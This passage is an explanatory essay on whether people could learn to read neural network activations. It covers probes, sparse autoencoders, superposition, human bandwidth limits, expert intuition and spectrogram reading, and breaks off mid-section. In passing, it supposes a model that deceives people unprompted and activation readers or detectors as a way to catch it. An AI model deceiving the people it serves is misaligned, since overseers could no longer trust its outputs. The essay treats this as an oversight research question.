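# Whether people can learn to read the internal representations of neural networks

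## What it would mean to read a network's internals

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, and each unit does a simple calculation and passes on one number. Engineers train the network on examples until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing the rules for those calculations themselves, and they usually cannot explain how the resulting network works. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every number between the input and the output, but to an untrained eye the printout looks like noise.

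Interpretability research tries to make sense of the numbers inside a network, mostly by using other programs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Another proposal is to train people directly on encoded activations until they develop an intuition for them. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what "reading" means.

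### One sentence inside a language model

Given the unfinished sentence "Diagnostic services play an", Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 32 layers (both figures are from *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026)). In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "an" also depends on "services" and "play". A feedforward network then processes each token's list separately, expanding it to 14,336 numbers, applying a non-linear function and reducing the result to 4,096. Both modules add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the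 final token's list into probabilities, with 0.75 for "essential".

Each of these numbers is an activation. The whole list at one layer is an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The network's representation of the sentence is the way it encodes the sentence in such vectors. If each of the four words were a single token, the residual stream alone would hold 4 × 32 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers across all 32 layers.

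The computation in a layer can be surprisingly specific. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons, or units in the middle of the feedforward networks, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They are spread over six layers in the first half of Llama. Setting all six to zero changed the top prediction for the paper's diagnostic sentence from "essential" to "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". Across a sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the same intervention shifted the probability of the model's top word by an average of 0.42, when that probability had averaged 0.57. Setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. Shilov and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the six and switching off almost all the other neurons in those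 layers, which have 86,016 in total. The only others they kept were four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts. The top word's probability moved by only 0.08.

This example is about as tidy as the inside of a language model gets, and most are less so. Shilov and colleagues found that small groups of neurons accounted for even one layer's contribution in only 10.3 per cent of held-out test prompts.

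### Why single numbers rarely have a meaning of their own

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform the whole residual stream, changing all 4,096 numbers, and then adjust the weights that follow to undo the change. The new model would behave exactly like the old one but have completely different activations. Anything a person had memorized about number 1,207 in the old model would be useless for reading the new one.

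The non-linear function applies to each neuron separately, which makes a property of the input more likely to correspond to a particular neuron, though often it doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in activation space, responds to. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂, an input that contains them at strengths x₁ and x₂ produces the vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

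Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks, including one they trained to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

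If feature A of the pentagon is at (1, 0), its two neighbours, B and E, are at about (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). Someone who sees only that the first number is 0.31 cannot tell whether B, E or a weak A is present. Both numbers together identify the feature as long as only one is present at a time, which is usually true when features are rare. Even then, a check along A's direction gives 0.31 when only B is present, and the network has to filter out this leakage or function despite it.

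Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity in neurons, as the title of the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, though the two are easily confused. A network can have enough dimensions for all its features and still have polysemantic neurons if the features don't line up with individual neurons. A rotation could then align each feature with its own neuron, which no rotation can do under superposition.

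The case against interpreting single neurons has also weakened during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed only about a hundred neurons to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as specific to one concept as those of features that a separate network has learned for this purpose. Over the wider range of activations, neurons are less specific than those features. So a very high activation may well mean something that a person could name, while a middling one is much harder to interpret. These findings don't show that the individual numbers of the residual stream can be interpreted.

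### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Meaning tends to lie along directions, so the standard tools look for them. To train a linear probe, which looks for a single direction, researchers freeze the model, collect activation vectors from inputs they have labelled (as medical text or not, for example) and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold, so it can detect a property that no single number carries.

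Results depend on where in the network the vector is taken from. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on language and vision models, with eight places to read from in every layer. The usual choice, the output of the last layer, was seldom the best. In language models, a normalisation step 60 per cent of the way through did better in most comparisons. In vision models, the inside of the last feedforward network was a good fixed choice. A person learning to read a model's activations would also have to choose where to read from, and the best place for a probe may not be the best place for a person.

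Sharkey and colleagues describe two well-known limits of probes. Probes detect only properties that someone thought to label, and they detect correlation, so a probe can succeed on a property that the network never uses.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an encoder turns the vector x into f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), a list with one strength for each dictionary entry, where σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training pushes down

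‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

which is the error of the rebuilt vector plus a charge for every entry in use. The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues built for Google's Gemma 3 models have between 16,000 and a million entries, with a target of 10 to 150 in use at a time. That is a far shorter list to look at than the original vector.

Google's release page compares these dictionaries to a microscope, which is fair up to a point, but their entries come without names. A person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate an entry and guess what they have in common, and the guess can go badly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recount a case in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The rebuilt vectors also lose information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on vectors rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million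 entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nor does an entry at zero prove that its property is missing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a specialised entry can absorb a broader property, so that the broader property's own entry stays at zero.

Both tools use a computer to do the reading. A probe that scores well shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the vector, but not whether a person who looked at the same 4,096 numbers would ever see it.

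### Three different skills

People who talk about learning to read a network can have any of three skills in mind.

One sense of reading a network's internals is reading its raw activations. The person gets every number in a vector, perhaps as a grid of grey squares or a chord of tones. The encoding changes only the form of the signal, and nobody has picked out the interesting numbers beforehand, so the person has to interpret them unaided.

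Reading a processed display is easier, because a program has already selected, compressed or clustered the activations. The display might list the active entries of a sparse autoencoder, plot thousands of vectors in two dimensions, or show feature visualisations, which are images computed to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Verbalisers, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, process the activations even further. When a viewer does well with any of these, the processing accounts for some of that success, and measuring how much requires a careful experiment.

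People can also learn a model's concepts or habits from examples, without seeing its activations. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have a good sense of when it will make things up. Sharkey and colleagues mention a more formal case, in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to top grandmasters. The researchers needed the activations to find those concepts, but the grandmasters learned them as chess ideas, without learning to read activations.

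Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. For example, we can infer almost nothing from the grandmasters' progress about whether they could have learned to read AlphaZero's activation vectors.

### A ladder of tests

"Reading" can also mean something more or less ambitious, whichever skill it involves. The five meanings below run roughly from least to most ambitious, and later sections place their results on this scale.

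The lowest level of reading is *telling two states apart*. The natural test is a choice between two options, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran such tests with 560 participants in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated some part of an image classifier, nine that barely activated it, and two more in the centre of the screen. Participants had to say which of the two belonged with the strongly activating images. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain that a neuron's score is the percentage of people who choose correctly. Experimenters can make the task harder by picking less extreme images. These tests use processed displays, but a test with raw activations could show two vectors and ask which came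 from a medical text. Passing it would prove little, because people could rely on any difference between the vectors, including one that only reflects the length of the input.

*Naming what the input was about* requires more. The person sees activations from a new, hidden input and has to say what it was. Material for a simple version is easy to produce. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) used prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and kept the 2,304 numbers that the model Gemma 2 2B produced at the last token. A person guessing the month at random would be right one time in twelve. The inputs should include near misses, and they have to be new because people are good at memorising pictures. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same demand of feature labels. They argue that examples chosen to fit a label are weak evidence, and that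 the label should also separate the feature from similar ones. A linear probe trained on the same vectors gives a useful second comparison. If the probe scores 95 per cent and the person 40, the person has learned something, but not enough to be useful in practice.

For *predicting what the model will do*, the reader commits to an answer before the output appears. This comes close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding. The test needs a control group that sees the input but not the activations, because most English speakers could guess that "essential" might follow "Diagnostic services play an" without access to Llama's internals. Readers who see the activations have to predict better than that group. The most informative cases are those where the model does something odd or an experimenter has interfered with it. A reader who looked at the activations after the six neurons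 were removed and predicted "crucial" would have shown real skill.

*Noticing that something is unusual* is a task where a human reader might do what a probe cannot, because nobody has to specify the oddity in advance. The test mixes a few abnormal activations, of a kind the reader has not met in training, into a long run of ordinary ones. False alarms matter as much as hits. If one case in a thousand is abnormal, and a reader catches 90 per cent of the abnormal cases but also flags 5 per cent of the normal ones, fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged cases will be abnormal. The position of this rung is debatable, because a person might sense that something is off without being able to name the input or predict the output.

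*Explaining why* is the hardest. It requires identifying which parts of the computation produced the output, and the test is to change those parts and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The experiment on "an" is a good model because it included random neurons for comparison and a reverse version. Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before. An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons does almost nothing, because the others make up for it.

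This last test poses a problem for the idea of a trained reader, because much perceptual skill is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. A person with only tacit skill might pass every other test but have trouble with this one. They could still point to the part of the display that looked wrong, and someone else could run the intervention.

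## Arguments for and against a trained human reader

One detailed plan for training people on encoded activations comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Nicholas / Heather Kross asked there for wacky and risky ways to make people more intelligent, in a question dated 14 July 2022 in LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* index. Quintin Pope answered that human brains have probably had too little text to learn from. DeepMind's research on scaling, which estimates how much training text a network of a given size needs, implies that a network as large as the brain would need far more than anyone can read in a lifetime. Pope wanted a faster way to take in text and mentioned interpretability only as a possible side benefit.

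### Turning latents into a sense

The plan starts with a collection of perhaps 20 gigabytes of good text, images and mathematics. A large model processes the collection, and a program converts the model's latents (activation vectors) into patterns of colour, sound or vibration. The learner receives each pattern alongside the original passage. At first the patterns would seem like noise, but Pope expected the brain to adapt until the learner could infer a passage's meaning from the pattern alone. The precedent was the Eyeronman, a vest that translates the layout of a wearer's surroundings into vibrations.

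Pope also hoped that people would absorb some of the model's abstractions. In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to imitate the internal vectors of a larger one, and here a person would take the small network's place. If the vectors contained concepts better than human ones, the person might learn them. Someone with a feel for the model's representations might then be able to help explain the model.

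Pope's plan mixes reading raw activations with reading a processed display, because it also allows the program to reduce the number of dimensions or remove irrelevant information. Both differ from absorbing abstractions, since a person could learn to recognise the pattern for "January" without gaining any new concept. In the side-by-side training, a learner could also read the text and ignore the pattern, so at least some trials would have to hide the text and ask for an answer.

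### Does each network have a private code?

Another user in the thread doubted this could work, because a network that starts from random weights probably represents concepts in its own way. Pope replied that one AI can use another's latents without special engineering, and that people who wear the vest learn an unfamiliar code.

Neither part of the reply fully answers the objection. Pope's example of joining two systems was DeepMind's Flamingo, which combined fixed layers from a text model with new layers that had to learn to handle images. Flamingo is evidence that a learner can adapt to a foreign code, but this took training on a scale that no person could match. The vest conveys a world that the wearer already knows. Someone who feels a vibration can look or reach out to find what caused it, and nearby objects presumably produce related vibrations, whereas activations with adjacent numbers,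 such as 1,207 and 1,208, have no such relation.

Still, people learn arbitrary codes all the time. Nothing about an apple makes "apple" the right word for it, yet a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 dictionary words, according to figures collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Learning them is worthwhile because a whole community shares the code and maintains it for generations. A network's code has no other speakers to correct a learner, and the learner's skill may be useless as soon as a new model replaces the old one. Someone might be able to learn such an idiosyncratic code, but it would rarely be worth the effort.

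The severity of this problem depends on how much of the code is idiosyncratic. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines this claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", even between networks and the human brain, but adds that measures of similarity disagree and that nobody has settled what the representations converge to.

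The similarity is mainly in the distances between inputs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) explains that two networks can use different coordinates and still have much the same geometry. Suppose one network encodes two inputs as (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another encodes them as (0, 3) and (−4, 0). Every number has changed, but the inputs are 5 apart in both networks. Memorising the first network's numbers would not help someone read the second. But a display of how far each new input lies from a dozen familiar ones would look the same for both, so the skill of reading it might carry over.

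That is a partial defense of reading a processed display, but not of reading raw activations. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that the main studies established convergence over groups of inputs, while individual inputs can make representations more or less alike. A reader looks at one input at a time, and the most interesting input is often an unusual one, for which a familiar geometry is least certain to hold.

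### How much a person can take in

Some mid-sized language models have activation vectors of 3,584 numbers. At 8 bits per number, one vector takes up 28,672 bits.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information throughput of human behaviour at about ten bits a second. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Perception without typing is hardly faster. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the rate was 11.8 bits a second. Their other estimates vary by a factor of about ten, and the table applies some of them to a single vector.

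| Activity or channel | Bits per second | Time for 28,672 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 | 98 minutes |
| Typing English | 10 | 48 minutes |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 11–17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | 10–16 minutes |
| Optic nerve, at most | about 100 million | 0.3 milliseconds |

The digit memoriser may be the fairest comparison for a beginner, to whom a vector means little more than a string of random digits. Typists also slow down sharply on random characters. The last row shows that the eye isn't the bottleneck, so a denser picture or an extra sense wouldn't help much.

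This is a problem for Pope's original aim. If the 20 gigabytes were all English text, they would hold about 20 billion characters, or about 20 billion bits at roughly one bit per character. A person would need 63 years without sleep to take them in at ten bits a second, and 14 years at the top reading rate. Recoding the text as latents would not raise the limit if it lies somewhere behind the senses. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about brain implants. They predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

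One objection is that people might absorb the patterns unconsciously, without the ten-bit limit. Zheng and Meister considered a similar objection using kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The experience reorganised part of the kittens' visual cortex, but learning that all lines fall within a 40-degree range instead of 180 amounts to only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. They know of no convincing account of a faster unconscious route. Xie and Alanwar report a reply from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That leaves some room for a trained reader, though naming what a vector means looks much more like deliberate thought than like controlling movement.

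In experiments from the 1950s, listeners who heard one tone at a time could reliably identify only about six pitches, and viewers could identify only about five levels of brightness. A grid with 256 shades of grey therefore has far more levels than anyone can name. People can identify more when several properties vary at once, but each added property helps less. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a sound, each with five possible values, to make 15,625 different sounds. Listeners' ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 kinds of sound, compared with 13.9 bits for a perfect listener.

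Practice can raise some of these limits. People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches. Most people can repeat back about nine binary digits, but the psychologist Sidney Smith reached about 40 by training himself to hear groups of digits as single items. A reader of activations might learn to group numbers in the same way, provided the same groups kept recurring.

### Why the comparison may mislead

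The figure of 28,672 bits measures a vector's capacity rather than the information it contains. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the ten-bit estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so how hard a typist presses the keys adds nothing. Comparing every bit of a vector with only the useful bits of human behaviour is unfair. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, similarly calls the raw bitrate of the senses "meaningless" because most of the input is so predictable.

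The number of bits a receiver has to take in also depends on what the receiver already knows. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that conversational English carries about 13 bits a second. An earlier estimate for speech in general was 39. The newer figure is lower because it accounts for a listener using context to anticipate the next word. An experienced reader of activations would also have expectations, and would need to read only the parts of a vector that differ from them.

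By a rough calculation, a sparse autoencoder could greatly reduce the amount a person has to read. If 50 of the 16,000 entries in its dictionary are active, specifying which 50 takes about 485 bits. Three more bits for the strength of each brings the total to 635, which would take 14 seconds to read at the top rate, compared with the length of a lecture for the original vector. The person would have to know the dictionary, and the rebuilt vector loses some information, as the previous section described.

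Ten bits a second is plenty for many questions. Picking one month out of twelve takes 3.6 bits, and deciding whether a text is medical takes one.

Finding the one bit is still hard. Suppose that medical texts shift each of the 3,584 numbers up or down by a twentieth of its standard deviation, and that the numbers otherwise vary independently. Someone who guesses whether a text is medical from a single number will be right 51 per cent of the time. The best use of twelve numbers gives 53 per cent, while a weighted sum of all 3,584 gives 93 per cent. Real activations are correlated, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A reader can judge the average brightness of a whole picture by eye, but it barely changes if half of the shifts go up and half go down. The reader would have to learn thousands of tiny weights by sight, which a linear probe can calculate.

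### Squeezing a vector into twelve channels

A designer might use a dozen tones or vibrating pads instead of showing every number. Each tone or pad would carry some mixture of the 3,584 numbers, and similar inputs should still sound or feel similar. How well this works depends partly on geometry.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a set of points in a space of many dimensions has a faithful copy in a space of fewer. In the version that Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from, n points can keep all their pairwise distances within a factor of 1 ± ε in k dimensions if

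k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³).

For 1,000 vectors, even if we allow an error of 50 per cent, the formula gives 24 × 6.91 / 0.5, or about 332 dimensions. Rojo and Nguyen reduce such bounds by 13 to 30 per cent, which would still leave more than 230. That many dimensions are sufficient, but a particular collection might fit in a smaller display. However, Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* that some collections need a number of dimensions proportional to log n / ε², whatever mapping is used.

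If each of twelve channels carries a random weighted sum of the original numbers, two vectors that are 10 apart will end up between 6 and 14 apart about 19 times in 20. A second pair that is 12 apart, differing in unrelated directions, will look closer than the first pair 27 per cent of the time. A reader would therefore repeatedly encounter different inputs that feel alike.

Random sums are a poor choice if the vectors use only a few of the available dimensions. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) notes that the number of channels can then depend on the dimension of the subspace containing the vectors rather than on the number of vectors. For example, twelve vectors, one for each month, span at most twelve dimensions, so twelve well-chosen channels can preserve every distance exactly. This is a reason to be suspicious of demonstrations with a handful of inputs, since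 a display that works perfectly for twelve months may fail on ordinary text.

Even carefully chosen channels can hide rare features from the reader. If a program picks the twelve directions in which ordinary vectors vary most, it discards the rest, and a rare feature that lies along a discarded direction will not change any of the twelve channels.

### Practice needs an answer key

Even with a good display, readers would need good training. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular cues to the right answer and the person has had a chance to learn them. They describe intuition as a form of recognition, so a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as a child who recognises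 a dog. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience produces expertise only with "immediate, accurate feedback".

A network meets the first condition better than most things that people try to read. The same input normally produces the same activations, and if a probe can extract a property from them, a valid cue must be there. Kahneman and Klein contrast this kind of regularity with the stock market, where any public clue to a share's future would already have changed its price. They also cite a review in which Shanteau found real expertise among grain inspectors and photo interpreters but poor performance among stockbrokers. Shanteau counted unchanging material as an advantage, and an activation display can stay on the screen for as long as the reader likes.

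The amount of practice needed also looks manageable. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer examples than that would provide. A computer could run 720 five-second trials an hour and show the correct answer after each.

Three questions make good training tasks because the experimenter can check the reader's answers: what text went in (the experimenter has it), what the model will do next (the experimenter can run it) and whether someone has tampered with the model (the experimenter did any tampering). But none of these tasks provides a known answer for what the model *represents*. A vector computed from a sentence about January may encode winter, the start of something or simply a capital letter, and knowing the sentence isn't enough to tell which.

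To train people to read a model's representations, a teacher would need labels from a probe, a dictionary entry, an annotator or another model. Any of these can be wrong, and a trainee would learn the errors too. Suppose the label "deceptive" comes from prompts that tell a model to lie. The trainee might learn to recognise those prompts and score well on every practice trial, but be unable to recognise when the model deceives someone without being told to.

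Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for situations in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made the hunches come true. A reader of activations could also learn the wrong lessons, for instance by checking only the vectors that already looked suspicious and never finding out about the rest.

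The reader's confidence would not reveal the problem either. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his judgements, even after statistics showed that they had almost no predictive value. People tend to feel confident when the evidence is consistent, so weak evidence can be very convincing if it is redundant. Thousands of correlated activations could easily provide such evidence.

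### Why not train a probe?

Anyone who has reliable labels for training a person can use them to train a linear probe instead, which is cheaper, gives the same answer every time and can check millions of vectors. Even at one hour of practice per probe, a person would need 72 working years to match the 144,000 probes in Odonnat and colleagues' study.

Older research on human judgement supports this argument. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test, and fitted a simple weighted sum to each clinician's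 answers. On new cases, these models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because people are less consistent than formulas. By analogy, a probe trained on a skilled activation reader's answers might well outperform the reader, but someone would first have to learn the skill.

Shane Barratt made an early case for a machine reader in *InterpNET* (2017). He considered it "not plausible" that a person could reason about a network's high-dimensional activations, and trained a second network to turn them into sentences. He tested this on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with human descriptions of each bird's visible features. The best version used the activations of a classifier with two hidden layers and scored 37.9 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human-written sentences. A version given only the features extracted from the image scored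 32.2, and one given only the classifier's final probabilities scored 35.0.

These results don't establish that the activations contain the classifier's reasoning, although Barratt took them as evidence for this. The training sentences described the birds, not how the classifier identified them. If people usually mention a sparrow's white belly, the second network learns to mention it too, whether or not the classifier used the belly. Replacing the human reader with a probe therefore doesn't solve the problem of the missing answer key.

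The best reply to the probe argument is that people may notice things that no label covers. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses then learned the cues from a training programme. Someone with a feel for activations might similarly notice a strange pattern, which researchers could then investigate, label and train a probe to detect.

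However, the comparison is weaker than it first appears because the nurses found new cues to a known outcome, and they eventually learned from time or a blood test whether they had been right. With the same records and outcomes, a statistical model might also have found the cues. The reader in this reply has to notice an outcome that nobody has defined. Without feedback on such cases, Kahneman and Klein's second condition is not met.

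Programs can also look for oddities without labels. A simple one measures how far each new vector lies from the ordinary ones and flags the most distant. This program, rather than the probe, is the right comparison for a human reader. A person might be able to judge which oddities matter, since a vector can be unusual because the model is about to do something dangerous or because the input contains a misspelt place name. To show an advantage on the test that hides a few abnormal activations among many ordinary ones, the person would have to catch faults that the program missed without raising more false alarms.

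## Experts who learned to read speech from spectrograms

A few people have learned to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. The darker a point is, the more energy the sound has at that moment and frequency. Spectrogram reading is the best-documented case of people learning to read such an unpromising signal.

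Spectrograms also contain a lot of data. For those in Lamel's *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (1988), a computer calculated the energy at 128 frequencies every millisecond, so each second of speech produced 128,000 grey values, about 36 times the length of a 3,584-number activation vector. But neighbouring points in a spectrogram are related. A dark band that drifts upwards is a single event, and readers see it as one. An activation vector drawn as a grid has no such bands. The processing that produces a spectrogram makes these events visible, and anyone who wants to train people to read activations would first have to find a layout that makes their structure visible too.

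### Why speech is hard to see

Spectrograms are hard to read because phonemes (distinct speech sounds, such as the k in "cat") don't each have their own shape. In *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*, Shankweiler and Fowler recount how Haskins Laboratories worked on a reading machine for blinded veterans after the Second World War. The early designs turned the letters of a text into a code of sounds, which people found much harder to learn than the researchers had expected. Progress was slow partly because the researchers wrongly thought of speech itself as an alphabet of sounds.

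Speakers start forming each sound before they have finished the last, so often no piece of the signal belongs to just one phoneme. Liberman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, explains that a single cue can therefore carry information about successive phonemes, and that the cues change with context. For example, a burst of high-frequency noise usually indicates a t, but before the vowel in "key" it could equally well be a k.

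Lamel demonstrates how a reader copes with this by working through a recording of one word. It starts with a burst, and the vocal cords don't begin to vibrate until 90 milliseconds later, which suggests p, t or k rather than b, d or g. The burst is strongest at about 1,600 Hz and at nearly three times that frequency, a pattern typical of k and g, so the sound must be k. A vowel follows, then a nasal sound that is probably n but might be m, then a hiss that is probably s. At the end of the next vowel, two of its formants (dark bands produced by resonances of the vocal tract) bend towards each other. This "velar pinch" means another k or g is coming. The cues don't show which, but a w follows, and "gw" is rare in English, so k is more likely. By the end, Lamel has one or more candidates for each of ten sounds, and "consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits them.

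### From Visible Speech to Victor Zue

Ralph Potter and colleagues at Bell Laboratories began the earliest research on spectrogram reading in 1943 and described it in *Visible Speech* (1947). They hoped that deaf people could follow speech on a display that drew spectrograms as someone talked. Gabrys reports in *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* that their trainees learned about four words an hour, and that the words they already knew did not help them learn new ones. The trainees seem to have been memorising what each word looked like rather than learning to read.

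A later experiment by Greene, Pisoni and Carrell shows how much people can achieve by memorising spectrograms. After 22 hours of training on 50 words, eight people identified 95 per cent of the training spectrograms, 91 per cent of those from new recordings by the same speaker, and 76 per cent of those from new speakers. These are good results for beginners, but they would not be enough to read an ordinary sentence.

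By the late 1960s, many researchers thought that reading continuous speech by eye was impossible. Liberman and three colleagues argued in 1968 that "no amount of training" would give the eye the necessary decoder. The experiments of the early 1970s seemed to support them. Klatt and Stevens tested two speech researchers, who fully identified only 33 per cent of the sounds in 19 sentences, and Svensson's 14 readers averaged 38 per cent on meaningless Swedish sentences. But both tests were harsh, because Klatt and Stevens let their readers see only 300 milliseconds at a time and Svensson allowed only one answer per sound.

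Victor Zue, a speech scientist at MIT, had studied spectrograms for an hour a day over several years, at least 2,000 hours in all, when Ron Cole and others tested him. The test used 23 utterances by two men, which three phoneticians had also transcribed. Zue could give each sound up to three labels, and for about 85 per cent of the sounds at least one label matched at least one phonetician's. His first choice matched for 67 per cent. The phoneticians agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time, but Zue's 85 per cent was easier to reach because he had several chances to match any of three people. Even so, his results showed that a person could learn to read spectrograms, which Liberman and colleagues had ruled out.

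Rudnicky, Cole and Zue (1978), in *Performance of an expert spectrogram reader. II*, found from videotapes that an expert first divided the spectrogram into segments and then labelled them. Lamel adds that experienced readers often skip explicitly dividing the spectrogram and start with the sounds that are easiest to recognise.

Cole and Zue went on to run three more experiments:

- Five graduate students, who had learned some spectrogram reading from Zue in a course, labelled five unfamiliar sentences. They got about half of the sounds right at the first choice and another 30 per cent at the second or third. Lamel puts their experience at ten hours.
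- Zue labelled 11 spectrograms as fast as possible, in a single pass from left to right. With practice, his time fell from about 12 seconds a sound to about 3. He was right within three choices about 85 per cent of the time (Lamel gives 81), and his slower readings were no more accurate than his faster ones.
- Zue named single words inside a phrase he already knew. He got 21 of 25 right on the first trial, at about 2.3 seconds a sound.

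At three seconds a sound, reading "consequence" would take half a minute, while saying it takes about a second. English has roughly 40 phonemes, so naming one conveys at most 5.3 bits. Zue was reading at less than two bits a second, well below the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. Someone who read activations at this speed could study a few interesting cases but could not monitor a model as it ran.

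Zue's success mattered to speech research because it showed that the acoustic signal contains enough information to identify speech sounds. Some researchers had believed that the signal alone was too ambiguous and that listeners also had to use grammar and meaning. Zue also labelled sounds more accurately than the automatic systems of the time. In neural networks, a linear probe can already show that activations contain particular information, without a human reader.

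### Five readers and 299 speakers

These results came from one expert and a few voices. Lamel wanted to test more readers on many more speakers, and to make sure they weren't guessing words. The test used 615 snippets of continuous speech from 299 speakers. Each contained a stop consonant (p, t, k, b, d or g), sometimes with another consonant beside it, and a vowel on either side. Readers had to identify the stop, so random guesses would be right about one time in six.

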